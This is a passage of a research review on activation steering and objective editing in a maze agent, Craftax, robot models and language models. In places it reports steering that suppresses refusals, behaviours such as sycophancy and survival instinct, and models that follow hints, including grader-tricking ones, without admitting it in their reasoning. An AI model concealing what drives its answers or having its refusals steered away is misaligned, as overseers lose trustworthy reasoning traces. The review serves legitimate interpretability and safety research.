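Mini and colleagues computed the cheese vector with the mouse at the start of the maze, by taking the network's activations with cheese present and subtracting its activations with the cheese removed. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, this just reproduces the activations without cheese. The activations are different elsewhere in the maze, so subtracting the vector there tests whether its effect carries over to positions it wasn't computed from.

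In mazes 0 to 99, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. A random vector of similar size made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent instead, so the effect isn't just from disturbing the network. But each maze had its own vector, so the results show that a vector works at new mouse positions in the same maze, but not whether it works in new layouts.

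Adding the vector did almost nothing. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting it hides the cheese at one place in the picture. If so, adding it would have little effect because the network already detects the cheese. Subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese in mazes 0 and 12 but not in maze 7, so the explanation is only approximately right.

Grietzer's explanation also predicts when a vector will carry over. Maze 0's vector worked in maze 795, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same place. The vector did nothing in maze 3. Vectors carried over only if the new cheese was within about two tiles of the old. In a 25-by-25 maze, the squares within two tiles form a 5-by-5 block, so if the cheese's position were random, a stored vector would work in only about one such maze in 25.

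Turner made the top right vector by opening a path to the very top right square of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there, and he did not know why. In maze 0, the effect was small at a strength of 0.5 and strong at 1. It was not much stronger at 5, and at 20 the mouse mostly moved down or left.

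Turner then tried three transfers:

| Vector from | Used in | What the mouse did |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 0 | Maze 2 | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze 0 | Maze 28 | Went up and then right, but not quite to the corner |
| Maze 1 (small) | Maze 60 (large) | Went to the middle of the maze |

The last result probably occurred because the vector marks a position in the picture rather than the top right corner of the maze. The game places a small maze in the centre of the picture and fills the space around it with wall, so the top right corner of a small maze is near the middle of the picture. A vector marking that position would draw the mouse to the middle of a large maze. The corner and the position coincide in every maze of one size, so only a maze of another size could distinguish the two explanations.

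Turner checked the cheese vector method on the other fourteen networks by eye as well. The result for the 2-by-2 network was ambiguous because that network rarely goes to the cheese, and the result for the 14-by-14 network was less clean than most. In the 6-by-6 network, adding the vector made the mouse seek cheese more in maze 0, which never happened in the 5-by-5 network. Turner had chosen the layer by subtracting the vector at every layer of the 5-by-5 network and picking one that looked interesting, so the other networks were a fair test of that choice.

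### Did the edits change what the mouse wants?

One reader of the first write-up asked why the team called channel 55 part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only record where the mouse believes the cheese is. Turner replied that changing this belief is one way to redirect the mouse's motivation, and that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations like this one. The reader agreed with the second point but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a system that makes complicated plans.

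The objection is a good one because, in the formula *a* = *S*(*g*, *m*(*x*)), overwriting channel 55 seems to change the system's picture *m* and not its target *g*. The mouse acts as if the cheese were somewhere else. Subtracting the cheese vector also changes *m*, since it mostly hides the cheese. The top right vector is a better candidate for changing *g*, but if it marks a position in the picture, it may not change *g* either.

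A false belief about where the cheese is can only send the mouse to a different place, not make it avoid cheese or collect something that the network doesn't represent. This limits what the experiment can show about other objectives, though it doesn't matter if the aim is just to send the mouse to a square. Turner agreed that retargeting a highly capable system in this way would probably be impractical and said he was more interested in how such motivations are built.

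### How much of the test was held out

The experiments differ in how far their mazes were separate from those used to choose the edit.

| Edit | What went into choosing it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting eleven channels | Channels picked by looking at them | 200 mazes | Most likely move changed in 40% (cheese elsewhere) or 11% (cheese in same place) |
| One activation at +5.5 | Strength tuned by hand on maze 0 | First 100 mazes, cheese removed | 0.647 on 13-by-13 mazes |
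| Eleven channels at +1.0 | Strength tuned | First 100 mazes, cheese removed | 0.695 on 13-by-13 mazes |
| Cheese vector in its own maze | Layer picked after trying all of them | 100 mazes, one vector each | Strong effect |
| Cheese vector in another maze | Same layer | A few mazes, judged by eye | Worked if the cheese was within about two tiles |
| Top right vector in another maze | Same layer | A few mazes, judged by eye | Mixed |

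The single-activation edit provides the best test of transfer between layouts. The team set its strength using maze 0, so at most one of the 100 test mazes influenced that choice. The other mazes were new to the edit, but the network may have seen some of them in training, which used mazes from the same generator. The team reports adjusting the strength of the eleven-channel version to increase success but doesn't report which mazes it used, so that version's advantage of 0.048 may be partly due to tuning.

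Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes in this test to reduce variation between runs. This is reasonable for comparing squares, but it makes the test easier. With cheese in the maze, the old target would compete with the new one, since the edit changes one activation and leaves the rest of the network's information about the cheese in place. Someone who wants to replace an agent's objective needs to know which target the agent would pursue. The paper's pictures include mazes in which the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the edited location, but the averages of 0.647 and 0.695 don't cover mazes with cheese.

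Mini and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on 100 mazes with the cheese present, but they made each vector for the maze it was tested on. When they moved a vector between mazes, they looked at individual examples and reported no success rate. They write in the appendix that top right vectors "often" transfer, but their three examples are too few to show how often.

All the mazes also come from one generator. In their version of the task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes of a fixed size with randomly placed blocks. These mazes can have several shortest routes to the cheese, but the path probability formula assumes only one, so it would need a new definition. Using both kinds of maze would be a harder test of whether an edit works in new layouts than any in the 2023 study.

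### Later studies of the same networks

Two studies from 2024 looked again at the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, but neither tested an edit.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a post from September 2024, put the 5-by-5 network's mouse in 15-by-15 mazes with no inner walls. The cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. Simple classifiers trained on the activations to tell whether the maze contained cheese were nearly perfect at most layers and still about 90% accurate at the output, even though the cheese often made no difference to the mouse's behaviour. At the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. The cheese's effect on later layers shrank considerably once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

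This helps explain why an edit can write a target into the network and still fail to move the mouse. The information that cheese is present reaches every layer, but it affects the network's actions mainly at short range. The author points out that an empty maze is very unlike the training mazes and that the study shows only correlations.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found that the network had a strong tendency to move towards the corner. In a maze with no cheese, it gave "up" a probability of more than 80%. The network might just tend to move up, so they built a maze in which going left brought the mouse closer to the corner. There, the network gave "left" a probability of 96%. When they put the mouse in the top right corner with the cheese to its left, the network gave moving towards the cheese a probability of less than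 10%. Each of these results comes from a single maze.

More recent work suggests that vectors like those from the maze study depend on the target being visible in the input. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer one. The network took the top route 43% of the time without steering and 41% of the time with an ordinary steering vector made from successful trips by each route, even though the researchers had chosen the steering strength on separate validation data. Two more elaborate steering methods did little better, at 45% and 49%.

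The method failed because the network has no memory, so its activations depend only on its current observation. At the square where the routes split, that observation is the same whichever way the agent is about to go, so the difference between the two sets of activations is zero. The activations differ only after the choice, so the vector describes where the agent has ended up, not what made it go there.

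Poupart and colleagues' own method calculates which change in activations would make the rewarded moves more likely. It raised the share of trips by the top route to 82%, while retraining the network's weights raised it to 86%. This was a different and much simpler network, and the researchers fitted and tested their edits in the same two-route environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edits work in new layouts.

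The maze study relied on pairs of different pictures. The cheese vector comes from comparing a picture with cheese to one without it, and the top right vector comes from comparing two pictures with different walls. Because the pictures in each pair differed, the network's activations differed before the mouse moved. If researchers wanted the mouse to prefer one of two routes to the same cheese, they would have no such pair to compare.

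## New tasks for edited game agents and robots

The mouse in the maze had only one kind of task, so experiments on it can't show whether an edited objective would hold in a different kind of task. Games with many tasks and robots that follow written instructions are better for testing this.

### Looking for a goal in Craftax

Researchers tried Wentworth's idea of retargeting an agent's search in Craftax, a Minecraft-like game, and found no stored goal to rewrite. *Searching for Goals* describes this preliminary work in more detail. A Craftax player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights for 1 billion steps of the game. It chose its moves from a record of past observations.

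The researchers first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict goals and subgoals they thought it might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the raw observation, because what the player sees and carries often makes the next step obvious. A player with a pickaxe who is standing beside coal will probably mine it. The researchers concluded that the activations held no information about goals beyond what the agent could observe. When they used the probes' directions as steering vectors, the agent did not take up other goals.

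The tie between the two sets of probes doesn't rule out a stored goal. Even if the agent stores "get coal" somewhere, a probe on the raw observation will predict the goal just as well as a probe on the activations if the goal always follows from what the agent can observe. The comparison could reveal a stored goal only at moments when the same observation goes with different goals, for example when the agent is halfway through something it began earlier. The failed steering is more informative but still not conclusive, since a direction can represent a concept without influencing behaviour.

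### Copying a few weights

The second approach edited the weights, in three steps:

1. The researchers trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, and heavily penalised changes to the weights.
2. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed, and copied only those at the top of the list into the original agent.
3. They measured the original agent's average return (its total reward in an episode) under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

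Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well as the retrained one.

Craftax generates a new world for each episode, so this result is good evidence that the edit works in new layouts. If no agent could achieve a higher return than the retrained one, the transfer score is about 1. But the researchers tested each edit in the same game and with the same reward that they had used to make it. Most of the new rewards were for things that the ordinary game already rewards the first time the agent does them, and the other two were for actions that help it get around and explore. The researchers didn't test edits toward unfamiliar goals, or whether any edit carried over to a different task. Returns under the new reward also don't measure locality, such as whether an agent that now hunts cows is still as good at avoiding monsters.

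The small number of changed weights is limited evidence that the network has a separate place for goals. A penalty on the absolute size of each change pushes training to leave most weights alone, so training would tend to change few weights even in a network with no such place.

*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that researchers can partly retarget, but no long-range reasoning that they could aim at a chosen goal. On this reading, retraining the agent to gather coal just strengthens habits that were already relevant to coal, as shard theory would predict. The weights that changed seemed to be tied to particular goals, rather than forming a common set that could be pointed at any goal. The write-up calls the evidence inconclusive, which seems right. Researchers would first have to train the agent to do anything it had never practised, and copying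 the weights afterwards would only store the result compactly.

### How a robot moves

Robots offer more varied tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Many of these models have two parts. The first, built from an existing model that handles images and text, processes the scene and the instruction. The second, called the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short series of movements. Much of the research uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the ten tasks of its Object suite, the robot puts different groceries in a basket. In the ten Spatial tasks, it has to pick the right bowl by its location. The ten Goal tasks are more varied and include pushing objects and operating a stove.

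In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) edited how the arm moves rather than what it does. They used two models, the small SmolVLA and the larger π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. They recorded activations in the action expert while the robot worked, then compared the quarter of activations linked to the slowest movements with the quarter linked to the fastest.

Ordinary steering vectors gave erratic results, even though a linear classifier could separate the two groups of activations almost perfectly in the later refinement steps. The vectors for "faster" and "slower" often changed the speed in the same direction. Khayatan and colleagues found that the two groups form clouds of different shapes, so shifting one in a straight line doesn't make it match the other.

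Their own method instead pairs fast activations with slow ones so that the total squared distance between partners is small. To slow the arm down, it finds the recorded fast activation nearest to the current one and moves the current activation halfway to that recorded activation's slow partner. It doesn't change activations that a classifier already labels as slow.

Khayatan and colleagues tested the method in four settings that were progressively less like the data used to make the edit. The table gives the results for slowing the arm. They called a change significant if an edit with no effect would produce a shift at least that large less than 1% of the time (*p* < 0.01).

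| Setting | Source of the edit | Test | Slower in the intended way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Some starting positions of one task | Other starting positions of that task | Yes, except SmolVLA on Goal (*p* = 0.09) |
| Many tasks | Some starting positions of all tasks in a suite | Other starting positions of those tasks | Yes |
| Unseen tasks | Some tasks in a suite | The suite's other tasks | Yes |
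| Disjoint suites | One suite | A different suite | Yes, except π0.5 on Goal (*p* = 0.032) |

This is some of the best evidence that an activation edit can work on tasks that weren't used to make it. An edit made from many tasks was also more consistent than an edit made from one, which supports the view that how widely an edit works depends partly on the data used to make it.

The edit did not work equally well in both directions. When Khayatan and colleagues tried to speed π0.5 up with an edit from another suite, the changes on Spatial and Goal were not significant (*p* = 0.494 and 0.567). Making the arm move more vertically worked in even fewer cases. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that a robot normally slows down and lowers its arm to grasp or place an object, so an edit towards "slower" or "lower" strengthens what it already does. Shafran and Geva found a similar pattern in language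 models.

The tests were not fully held out. Khayatan and colleagues chose the layer and the halfway strength after comparing alternatives on the same three suites. They used the same values throughout, so this probably improved the results only a little. Developers had also trained both models on LIBERO, so the models had already seen the tasks that were new to the edit. A statistically significant effect can also be small. On longer tasks, slowing the arm reduced its average speed by 0.024 and cut the success rate from 96% to 90%.

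Speed is a way of moving, not a goal. Every task involves some speed, so an edit for speed can apply to any task, whereas "put it in the basket" means nothing in a scene without a basket. The study therefore shows that an edit can work on a different group of tasks, but not that an edited objective can. Changing how a robot moves can also make it fail at its goal. On the Object suite, reducing vertical movement kept the arm too low to lift groceries into the basket.

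### How often a robot succeeds

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tried to make a robot better at the task it already had. They took a π0.5 model trained on ordinary LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a version with changed backgrounds or rearranged objects. They chose 15 tasks in which the unedited robot succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time. They left out LIBERO-PRO's changes to instructions and object appearance because π0.5 either failed almost completely or succeeded nearly every time on those.

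For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs and trained linear classifiers to tell the two kinds of activation apart. They then steered along a classifier's direction:

*r′* = *r* + *sα* (‖*r*‖/‖*w*‖) *w*

Here *r* is the activation, *w* is the classifier's direction, *α* is the steering strength and *s* is +1 or −1. The fraction scales the change to the size of the activation. They tried five strengths in 20 runs each, then tested the best one in 150 runs.

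The average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, and 12 of the 15 tasks improved. With a random direction, the average was 44.0%. On two tests with a real robot arm, pulling out a USB connector and removing a memory module from a motherboard, the average success rate rose from 18% to 38%. The method also raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a model with a different design, from 35.4% to 55.4% over eight tasks.

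It is doubtful that the edit adds anything like "try to succeed". The classifier's direction *w* points towards failure, so one would expect *s* to be −1, but Lei and colleagues ended up using +1 in 6 of the 15 tasks, including one in which success rose from 39% to 90%. They suggest that the direction tracks some factor that a task can have too much or too little of.

The direction, its sign and its strength all came from the task on which Lei and colleagues tested them. The layouts and backgrounds were new to the robot but not to the edit, so the main results can't show transfer. Two smaller tests are more relevant, because they used a vector from one version of a task on another version:

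- For "put the bowl on the plate", a vector from the version with a new background raised success from 62% to 86% in the version with rearranged objects. The vector made for the rearranged version had not helped at all.
- For putting alphabet soup in a basket, a vector from the rearranged version lowered success to 46% in the version with a new background, where the unedited robot had averaged 59%.

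Lei and colleagues think the robot's mistakes explain the difference. In both bowl tasks, its main mistake was grasping the bowl badly. In one soup task it confused the soup with butter, and in the other with salad dressing, so a vector that fixed one confusion did not help with the other. Two cases can't establish this explanation, but it is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that steering language models transferred worse between settings where the unsteered model behaved differently.

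The instruction sets the robot's goal, and the edit makes the robot more likely to achieve it. This distinction is a little blurred in seven of the tasks, where the robot mostly failed by making a wrong decision, such as picking up butter when the instruction said soup. Steering raised success in those tasks by about 25 percentage points, so it affected which object the robot went for, but only by bringing the robot back to the object in its instruction. Nobody tested whether an edit could make the robot pursue something else in a layout that the edit didn't come from.

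### Which task a robot does

An edit that gives the robot a different target is closer to an objective edit. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) kept π0.5's written instruction the same and changed only the activations for the word that names the goal. In one scene, one black bowl is on a stove and another is on a wooden cabinet, and the robot is instructed to take the one on the stove. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active on "stove" or "cabinet", then switched off the "stove" features and set the "cabinet" features to their usual values.

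They used only scenes in which the instruction mattered, because robots often ignore it and take their target from the scene, and an edit to the words is then unlikely to redirect them. Without any instruction, π0.5 still completed 61 of 100 runs on the Spatial suite. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

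These are Perales Valdes and Garg's results for edits at the first of the 18 layers. Each number is how many of 20 runs ended with the robot completing the *new* task:

| Change of target | 16 features per word | Up to 64 features per word | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on stove → bowl on cabinet | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Bowl on cabinet → bowl on stove | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Soup → salad dressing | 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
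| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 0 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 10 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 19 | 3–4 |

With the right number of features, the edit worked about as well as giving the robot the other instruction, which succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 runs. But the right number varied by scene, and choosing the wrong one could give 0 successes in 20 runs. An ordinary steering vector at twice its natural length also worked, redirecting the robot in 8 to 10 of 10 runs in the two bowl scenes.

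In the full set of experiments, the robot completed the original task in 89% of the runs where it didn't complete the new one, so failed edits usually left its skills intact. This would happen if the network held another copy of the old target, and there is evidence that it does. Edits to the goal word's activations worked only up to layer 6 for a location and layer 2 for an object. When Perales Valdes and Garg also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and for the camera images, they could still change the task as late as layer 13. So the goal seems to start at the word and spread to the activations for the camera images. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) also reports that π0.5 stores information about its task at image positions, whereas the robot model MolmoAct2 forms it at the text positions after the instruction. An edit that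 works in one model could therefore miss a copy in the other.

Perales Valdes and Garg changed the robot's target, but they built each edit for the scene in which they tested it, and the robot could already do both tasks.

### New combinations of old tasks

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, edited the robot model π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to do tasks it had not trained on. π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but it usually failed to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. Li made 20 new tasks of this kind, each joining the start of one trained task to the end of another.

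For each trained task, Li averaged π0's activations at the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations. To do a new task, the robot received the new instruction and an edit that shifted gradually from one trained task to the other. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the averages for the two tasks, the edit adds

(1 − 2*α*)(*T*₁ − *T*₂)

where *α* rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the run. The edit therefore pushes towards the first task at the start, has no effect halfway through, and pushes towards the second task at the end.

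The edit raised success on the 20 new tasks from 9% to 83%. The robot succeeded about 97% of the time on its trained tasks, and taking that as the ceiling gives a transfer score of (83 − 9)/(97 − 9), or about 0.84. A much simpler method, in which Li gave the robot the first task's instruction and switched to the second halfway through, succeeded 69% of the time, a score of about 0.68. Success with the edit fell to 25% when Li left the instruction blank, so the edit also depended on the new instruction.

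The result is impressive, but Li did the planning. Li chose the two trained tasks for each new one and set the timing of the switch, shortening it for one task in which the objects were close together. The robot only carried out these steps, so the result doesn't show that an edited goal generates its own steps, as the retargeting view predicts it would.

### Names that mean places

Li also found that π0 apparently linked "wine bottle" to a location rather than to the object. In one new task, "put the orange juice on the stove", the juice stood where the wine bottle had been during training, and the bottle was elsewhere on the table, within reach. Li steered the robot with the activations for a task about the wine bottle, and it went to the bottle's old position and picked up the juice. When Li moved the target objects in the Object suite to a new position, π0 and three other models all scored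 0%. Their arms went to the old position and picked up anything that was there.

Grant and colleagues saw something similar in π0.5. They recorded the activations in the last two layers of its action expert during one task, then pasted them in, moment by moment, while the robot faced another scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the robot followed the path of the recorded task. On a real arm, they made the recording and then moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

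They take this as evidence that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, but the experiment can't fully support that. The last two layers come just before the movement, so pasting in their activations at every moment is close to replaying a recorded movement. A replayed movement would go to the old position whatever the network's goal had been. Without the edit, the real arm went to the object's new position.

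Lei and colleagues' soup task also counts against the idea that the robot always treats an object's name as a location. After they rearranged the objects, the unedited π0.5 often picked up the butter, but the steered robot usually found the soup in its new position. But their steering vector came from successful runs in that same arrangement, so it might only have pushed the arm towards the new position.

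When Perales Valdes and Garg's edited robot goes for the bowl on the cabinet, it may be following a target, "the bowl on the cabinet", or only heading for a position on the table. They could find out by moving the cabinet after the edit, much as psychologists test a rat that has learned to find water.

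## New answer formats and task framings for language models

Researchers can test whether an edit holds on new tasks more easily in language models than in robots, because a new task only takes a new prompt. Tan et al. and Braun et al. used multiple-choice questions, but most people care more about what a model writes in its own words, and a model that picks the honest option in a quiz could still write a misleading email.

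### From letters to sentences

Nina Rimsky and colleagues, whose 2024 method Tan and colleagues used, also tested their multiple-choice vectors on open-ended questions. They reported limited transfer, according to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026).

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, reached the more encouraging conclusion that their findings generalize to free text. They compared four ways of building a vector from the same examples in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. One took the usual average of differences between activations, two used the line along which the activations, or the differences between them, varied most, and the last used a classifier's direction. On multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, the average gave the target answer the highest probability for all seven. On open questions,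 it came first for four behaviours and second to the classifier for the other three.

The ranking of the methods carried over only in part from multiple-choice to open questions. Im and Li built new vectors for the open questions, from written answers instead of letters, so they didn't test whether a multiple-choice vector works on free text. The effects also look much smaller on open questions. On multiple-choice questions about refusing requests, the average probability of the refusing answer was 88% when they added the vector and 23% when they subtracted it. On open questions, the gap between adding and subtracting was 0.4 points on GPT-4's 10-point scale. Some of this difference may come from the vector's strength, which they tuned for the multiple-choice test but fixed at +1 and −1 for the open questions.

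They also prove that the average difference is the best vector in the sense that it is the *v* that minimises the average of ‖*h*₊ − *h*₋ − *v*‖², where *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations with and without the behaviour. But the proof covers only the kind of data the examples came from, so it does not show that the vector is best for a new format.

### One set of vectors, three results

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used separate questions to choose a layer for each behaviour. He then picked the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit, such as 3 percentage points. He kept the vectors, layers and strengths fixed from then on.

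On new questions in the same format, the vectors moved the average probability of the target answer by 12.4 points, compared with 12.5 on the tuning questions. Random vectors of the same length barely moved it.

For three of the behaviours, Raj then gave the models 24 open prompts each and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, to rate the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which were steered. These are the averages over the four models:

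| Behaviour | Steered against it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

The sycophancy vector could make the models more or less sycophantic. The refusal vector could make them refuse less but not more, and the hallucination vector made them invent more whether Raj added or subtracted it. Im and Li's measure, the gap between adding and subtracting a vector, would give 1.42 for sycophancy, 0.26 for refusal and 0 for hallucination. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, but that shows only in a comparison with the unsteered model, which this measure leaves out.

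The models already refused many of the prompts, which may explain the result for refusal. For example, Llama 3.1 declined to explain how to avoid paying taxes both without steering and when steered towards refusal, but gave tips on deductions when steered against it. Steering a model towards an answer it already favours can also make that answer less likely. On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, Im and Li found that adding the average vector lowered that answer's probability by 34 points for refusal and 53 points for survival instinct.

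For hallucination, the strength of the edit is a likelier explanation. Raj limited the loss of accuracy only on multiple-choice benchmarks. At the strengths he chose, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that models solve in writing, fell by about 10 percentage points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. If the edit makes a model slightly worse at everything, the model may invent more facts whichever direction the edit is applied in. Hundia and colleagues also warn that a judge can mistake broken text for hallucination.

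Raj let long answers run to 4,096 tokens, but Llama 3.1 still hadn't finished on 7 of 24 prompts when steered against refusal and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. He removed those prompts from that model's scores, so the table leaves out some of the worst failures.

The judge could also affect the results. Judging whether an answer agrees with the user's stated opinion is fairly easy, but spotting an invented fact requires knowing the truth. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

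When Raj applied the hallucination vectors to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that he had turned into two-option questions, they moved the answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 conditions. The vectors carried over to new two-option questions but not to prompts that called for sentences, so the change of questions probably wasn't the main reason they failed on those prompts.

Hallucination can be steered in free text. Hundia and colleagues built their vectors from answers that the model had written under instructions to show a behaviour or its opposite. Steering with these vectors raised Llama 3.1's hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rejected any setting that garbled too many answers. But unlike Raj, they tuned the strength on free text, and they used different prompts and a different judge. To find out whether the multiple-choice vector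 or its strength was at fault, someone would have to apply both kinds of vector to the same prompts at several strengths.

### Choosing a layer for free-form answers

Finding a good layer takes a lot of work, because researchers normally steer at every candidate layer and several strengths, then judge all the answers. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at 5 strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. They tried a shortcut using separability, one of Braun and colleagues' predictors of steering success, which can be computed from the data already used to make the vector.

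They steered at only the three most separable layers, which took 15 runs, and kept the best. The table shows how much of the improvement from the full search this recovered, as a median over five behaviours and three models.

| Vector made from | Most separable layer only | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, averaged over the whole answer | 89% | 100% |
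| Free text, just before the answer begins | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The shortcut therefore carries over to free text, especially with vectors averaged over the whole answer. But the medians hide some bad cases. For survival instinct in Llama 3.1, the shortcut scored 0.50, while the best layer scored 0.76. The individual scores are also rough, because each behaviour had only 32 test prompts.

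Hundia and colleagues also used the same geometry to detect whether a single answer showed the behaviour, but this did not transfer reliably to free text. They checked on which side of the midpoint between answers with and without the behaviour the answer's activations fell. On multiple-choice questions, this was almost perfect for myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), corrigibility and hallucination, but close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy. On free text, the results varied widely between behaviours and models.

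The two groups of activations for sycophancy overlapped a good deal, yet sycophancy was the behaviour for which Raj's vectors transferred cleanly to free text. The groups for hallucination were well separated, but its vectors failed in free text. These are only two behaviours in studies with different models, but they suggest that good separation on multiple-choice questions doesn't imply transfer to free text, a question Braun and colleagues had left open.

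### From short questions to emails and summaries

Even when both tasks call for free text, a steering vector may work in one but not the other. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 36 writing-style preferences, such as rhyme, sarcasm, emojis or a formal tone.

The researchers made a vector by comparing the model's activations when it answered everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under instructions to show a style or to avoid it. They used five such questions to choose the vector's layer and strength, keeping only settings at which the text stayed coherent. They then applied the vector while the model summarised documents (125 tasks) or wrote emails based on them (100 tasks).

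Some styles were hard to produce even on the original questions. In both models, bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone worked well, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect a whole text and resemble what models often write anyway. Rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line, but steering applies the vector equally to every token.

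Many vectors had a noticeably different effect in the new tasks. Second-person writing and headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became more pronounced. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues propose that transfer depends on how natural the steered style is in the target task. They suggest that because summaries are impersonal, it may be harder to steer a model to put personality into them.

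This is plausible, but they didn't measure naturalness, and one of their results doesn't fit it well. Emails normally address a "you", so the second person should have transferred easily to them. A simpler explanation is that the model already uses the second person without steering, writing "you should practise" when asked how to improve one's public speaking. The style would then score high on the original questions even if the vector did nothing, and there would be no steering effect to transfer to a new task. Comparing steered and unsteered scores in each task would settle this.

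Two other features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. One model rated the answers to short questions from 0 to 100, and another rated the emails and summaries from −2 to 2, so some of the apparent change may come from the judges. Each style was also tested on only one writing task, so the email styles may simply have been easier than the summary styles. Because of this pairing, the study shows how well vectors made from short questions work on two writing tasks, but not whether a vector made from emails would work on summaries.

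Researchers could test this idea properly by asking the unsteered model to use each style in each task, recording how well it does, and checking whether its performance predicts the vector's effect in that task. Tan and colleagues' comparison of unsteered behaviour in two settings is a rough version of this test.

Subbiah and colleagues also combined vectors, which Turner had hoped would give a model many possible settings. When they combined two styles on the short questions, the average score for a style fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. The method with the largest drop also kept the text most coherent. When they combined four styles in the writing tasks, ratings averaged zero or below for most methods on the scale from −2 to 2. The tuned strengths at which each vector had worked best no longer suited the combination.

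### Getting a model to admit that it saw a hint

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studies an edit closer to a change in honesty. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check for problems. But if a question comes with a hint, a model may follow the hint without mentioning it there.

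Nguyen and colleagues added a hint towards a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It was an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, a piece of metadata, a way to trick the grader, or a tip from an unethical insider. The questions came from three sets: BBH (reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general academic knowledge). They tried four ways of making a vector that would get the model to acknowledge the hint:

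- *Contrastive*: the difference in average activations between reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that didn't.
- *Synthetic*: the same difference, but with reasoning written from a template.
- *Specific*: a vector found by optimisation, which makes the model likely to write a sentence acknowledging the particular hint.
- *Generic*: the same kind of optimisation, but towards one fixed sentence about considering the hints in the problem, which names no particular hint.

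They measured the change in the share of answers that acknowledged the hint. This is the share that began to mention it minus the share that stopped, so an edit that only scrambles the reasoning should score about zero. Here are the results for the contrastive vector and the professor's hint in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. "Hidden use" is the share of answers following the hint that did not mention it.

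| Questions | Began to mention | Stopped mentioning | Net change | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% |
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% |

The vector hardly changed how often the model followed hints, so more frequent hint-following does not explain this result. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 7 points.

The four methods did about equally well. On MMLU, all four, including the generic vector, produced a net change of 24 to 28 points. This suggests the vectors do something broader than make the model mention one particular hint.

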